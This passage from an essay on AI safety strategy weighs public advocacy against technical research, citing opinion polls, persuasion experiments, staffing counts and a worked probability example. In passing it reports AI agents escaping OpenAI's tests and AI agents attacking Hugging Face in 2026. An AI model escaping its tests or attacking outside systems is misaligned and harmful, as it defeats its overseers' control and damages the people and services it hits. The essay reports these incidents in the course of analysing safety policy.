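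A public list of supporters is better evidence than a claim to have changed minds, because anyone can check the names. But ControlAI decides which results to report, and legislators who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who decline. Some would have supported the campaign without a meeting. Politicians also risk very little by signing a statement, and at the end of 2025 Britain still had no such rules. ControlAI could learn more by offering briefings to a randomly chosen half of a legislature and then comparing what members of each half did, such as sponsoring a bill or questioning a minister.

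The American state laws provide stronger evidence, because advocates sponsored or helped to shape the bills that California and Illinois passed. But advocates also sponsored SB 1047, which would have placed a much heavier burden on developers, and California's governor vetoed it. Advocates have got safety bills written and passed when leading companies could tolerate them, but not yet when most of those companies strongly opposed them.

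### The public

The most widely quoted figure on public opinion comes from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter at about the right pace, and 8 per cent too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

The figure was hardly new, though the summer's attacks and resignations had given people plenty of reasons for alarm. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent gave the same answer in February. YouGov (2026) got 71 per cent with a similar question in early May. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so small differences between their results mean little, but there is no sign of a large jump after July.

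Polls about human survival vary much more:

| Date | Pollster | What respondents were asked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Whether they were very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Late 2024 | YouGov | The same | 36% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Whether they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | Whether there is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

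YouGov asked the same question in both surveys. The first took place a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, when AI was getting heavy news coverage. Concern had fallen by ten points by the second survey, which MarketingProfs describes. It rose again after March 2025, according to a later YouGov report. If the warnings of 2023 frightened the public, the effect partly wore off within two years.

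The two polls from autumn 2026 show how much the results depend on wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about a potential threat, and 73 per cent were concerned. A week or two later, a poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* found that only 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction, while 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting by themselves, even though the agents' attack on Hugging Face had been in the news for two months.

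Fear of losing jobs to AI has grown. In April 2025, 56 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and by March 2026 70 per cent did, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which used the same wording both times. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had worsened after improving for two years, especially among young adults. AGI safety researchers have rarely made jobs their main subject, so they probably contributed little to this part of the public's unease.

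Support for a halt also depends on the choices people get. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, commissioned a poll in which just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted AI slowed but not stopped. But 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

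Such opinions influence politicians only if people vote or campaign on them, and the November 2026 exit poll could not distinguish fear of AI from dislike of data centres. AP-NORC found that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Either party could therefore still gain from the issue, but neither had yet persuaded many people.

### Experiments with warnings

Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to read one of four explanations of catastrophic risk, each about three minutes long, and then say how it had affected them. Seventy-nine per cent said they had become more concerned, and about as many said their support for federal regulation had increased.

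Wilson's experiment can't support his conclusion that public opinion is "highly tractable". Nobody read a neutral text for comparison, and 20 of the participants were his friends and relatives. He asked people to judge how much their views had changed right after showing them a text obviously meant to change them, so many probably gave the answer they thought he wanted. Field measured experts' opinions before and after reading and found almost no change. The two results may differ more because of the methods than because of the audiences.

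Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three experiments published in 2025, they showed news headlines about AI to a total of 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Some headlines described a threat to humanity, while others described immediate harms or the benefits of AI. People who read about the threat to humanity became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern in every group.

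This is the best evidence on the effects of warnings, because it has large samples and random assignment. It counts against the simplest version of the complaint, that the public has a fixed amount of worry and warnings about extinction use it up. But Timnit Gebru and other critics were at least as concerned about journalists and legislators, who do have limited space and time. The experiment measured how worried people feel, so it can't show which bill a committee would drop to make time for extinction risk.

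### How the field divides its effort

For most of its history, MIRI treated technical research as its main work. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communication first, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public published in September 2025.

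According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, MIRI had spent decades treating public persuasion as a distraction. In February 2026 its leaders met Bernie Sanders at their Berkeley office, and seven months later he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The meeting may have influenced the bill, but Sanders was already campaigning against the power of technology billionaires and may have needed little persuading.

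The rest of the field has also moved towards policy. Rough estimates suggest there were about three technical researchers for every person in policy and advocacy at the end of 2022, and about 1.2 in 2025. The estimates may define the two groups differently, so the true change could be smaller.

However, most people who work on policy do research. A 2025 count of staff at American organisations, based on their websites and LinkedIn profiles, found about 200 full-time researchers on AI governance and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. The count left out technical researchers, government staff and most professors. The advocate who compiled it was short of funding and had to guess how some people divided their time.

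He argued that this ratio was the wrong way round, because governance research does good mainly by helping advocates. Suppose, for illustration, that each researcher makes every advocate 1 per cent more effective. With 56 advocates, one more researcher adds about as much as half an advocate, so hiring another advocate is the better choice. With 500 advocates, the researcher would add as much as five advocates. The reasoning is sound if research reaches officials only through advocates, but it also reaches them more directly. Researchers helped to write the European code of practice, and California's experts shaped SB 53 through a report.

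For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their community had made. They did not agree, but common answers included relying too heavily on theory, being too insular, putting people off with extreme views and having ignored policy in the past. Nobody from MIRI took part, although several interviewees criticised it.

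In Transformer's account of this insularity, safety researchers often publish on their own websites and forums rather than in journals, work for organisations with the same few funders, and live near one another in London or the San Francisco area. One of those funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also Transformer's main funder. Self-publishing is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. But outside reviewers see less of the work before it spreads, and people who don't know the field have less reason to trust it. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

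Public campaigns aim to reach people outside this circle. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation and predicted that support for unrestrained development would eventually collapse.

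Irreplaceable modelled its campaign on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. That movement brought as many as a million people to a march in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the following year. The superpowers never adopted the freeze. They later agreed to cut their arsenals, but how much the movement contributed is disputed. The AI campaign had only just begun by early December. Polls were favourable, but nobody had shown that large numbers of people would march or change their vote over frontier AI.

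### A worked illustration

The best division of effort depends on what is holding safety back, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers have a 0.6 probability of finding a solution to some danger in time, and developers have a 0.2 probability of adopting it if it exists. Success requires both, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The second row of the table swaps these starting values.

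| Starting values | Success at first | After adding 0.1 to the chance of a solution | After adding 0.1 to the chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 0.6, adoption 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| Solution 0.2, adoption 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

Both rows start with the same chance of success, but the priorities are opposite because raising the lower probability by 0.1 does three times as much good as raising the higher one by 0.1. The priorities also depend on cost. In the first row, technical work would still be the better investment if a given sum raised the chance of a solution more than three times as much as the chance of adoption.

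In practice, work that changes one probability often changes the other. Research that makes a safety method cheaper lowers the alignment tax, so developers adopt it more readily. If a project raised the chance of a solution from 0.6 to 0.7 and the chance of adoption from 0.2 to 0.3, the probability of success would be 0.21, higher than either type of work achieves in the table's first row. Research can also persuade people by producing evidence of a danger. Outreach can attract researchers and money, or give researchers more time to work. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption to 0.3 and the chance of a solution to 0.65 would raise the probability of success to 0.195. A clumsy campaign that alienated AI researchers could lower both chances.

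Nobody knows the real values, and they differ from one danger to another. In July 2026, the monitoring of AI agents looked like the first row, because OpenAI had a working method but had not applied it to the tests from which its agents escaped. With superintelligence, the chance of a solution in time may be very low, because nobody has a reliable method of control, and adoption could be unlikely too.

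### Technical work first, outreach first, or both

Advocates of putting technical work first can point to unsolved technical problems. Companies could not yet prove that a superhuman system was safe, even if a government ordered them to and the public strongly supported the order. Good methods can also spread without a campaign, as training on human judgements did. And a technical result remains useful after an election, whereas a new president can revoke a policy on his first day.

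However, the methods that spread most easily often improve a product, so companies would probably have paid for them anyway. This is why Critch favoured research that companies neglect. Adding technical researchers also does not reliably bring a solution closer, because they can crowd into a fashionable subject. Dan Hendrycks has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, "misguided", and Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of this work.

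Wilson argues that outreach should come first. He thinks competition between companies makes safety research unlikely to catch up before someone builds AGI, and that only public pressure on governments can delay AGI long enough. MIRI holds a more pessimistic version of the same view. If they are right about how little time remains, the value of most technical work depends on a slowdown. Companies could also adopt some useful measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, without waiting for research.

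But a campaign for more time has to persuade several governments, including China's, and the pauses of 2026 lasted only days or weeks. Extra time also helps only if people use it to make AI safer, and doing that well during the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have required many more technical staff.

In the most convincing examples of influence, technical work and outreach depended on each other. Anthropic's May 2025 test results made it harder to repeat Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR investigated what the agents had done and advised senators. Campaigners alone could not have produced this evidence, and senators probably would not have found it in a technical paper.

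The two activities also need different people. A mathematician who becomes a lobbyist may help neither, so an individual's skills should often count for more than the field's overall ratio. The American staffing count gives funders a reason to hire more advocates in governance, where many researchers already produce proposals but few people present them to legislators. The count did not cover technical research, so it doesn't justify moving people out of that work.

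### Objections to outreach

Some people worry that outreach will turn AI safety into a partisan cause. In a YouGov poll at the turn of June 2026, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September survey the figures were 76 and 54 per cent, a gap of 22 points instead of 5. President Trump had called the warnings a hoax ten days before that survey began. Different pollsters can get different gaps even when opinion hasn't changed, but the direction is worrying for anyone who needs votes from both parties.

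The parties still largely agree on other questions. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) early in the year that the government had done too little to regulate AI. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Campaigners may therefore keep more Republican support by asking for human control and outside checks than by attacking the whole industry.

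Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would lose sight of catastrophic risk. It would have to take up data centres, jobs and children's safety to attract a crowd, and legislators might then address only those issues. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will act on AI in any case and will listen to whoever has organised. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. The poll supports both of them, because a movement concerned only with extinction would stay small, and a broader one would have many members who cared more about something else.

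Losing credibility is a more immediate danger. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him. Recordings had emerged of him talking about burning down AI laboratories, language he said he regretted. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted on the Discord server of PauseAI, an activist group. PauseAI condemned the attack.

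Scientists should not hide what they believe because of one violent person. Transformer notes that decades of alarming messages about climate change have not led to the violence one might expect. But the violence does give campaigners good reason to choose their words carefully and to offer frightened people lawful ways to act. Experts also lose trust when they state uncertain forecasts as facts, because the public remembers the ones that fail.

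Others object that campaigners ask for things too early. Some of McLean's interviewees thought the call for a pause was unhelpful. A vague demand is easy to refuse, and a law based on poor tests could leave companies complying with the wrong rules for years. But waiting can also slow the response to an attack. Companies could respond to the July attack more quickly because researchers had proposals ready. Raising a demand early does less harm if campaigners also say which parts nobody can carry out yet.

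The objection with the most historical support is that warnings about AGI also advertise it. Early safety researchers often avoided publicity because they feared starting a race. Transformer calls this fear justified, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. The people who took the warning most seriously added a strong competitor, although DeepMind already existed and someone would probably have built large language models anyway.

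This matters less in 2026, when investors and governments hardly need safety campaigners to convince them that AI is valuable. It still matters in briefings for officials. If a briefing convinces a defence minister that AGI is close and will decide the next war, but not that its makers may be unable to control it, the minister has a reason to build it faster.
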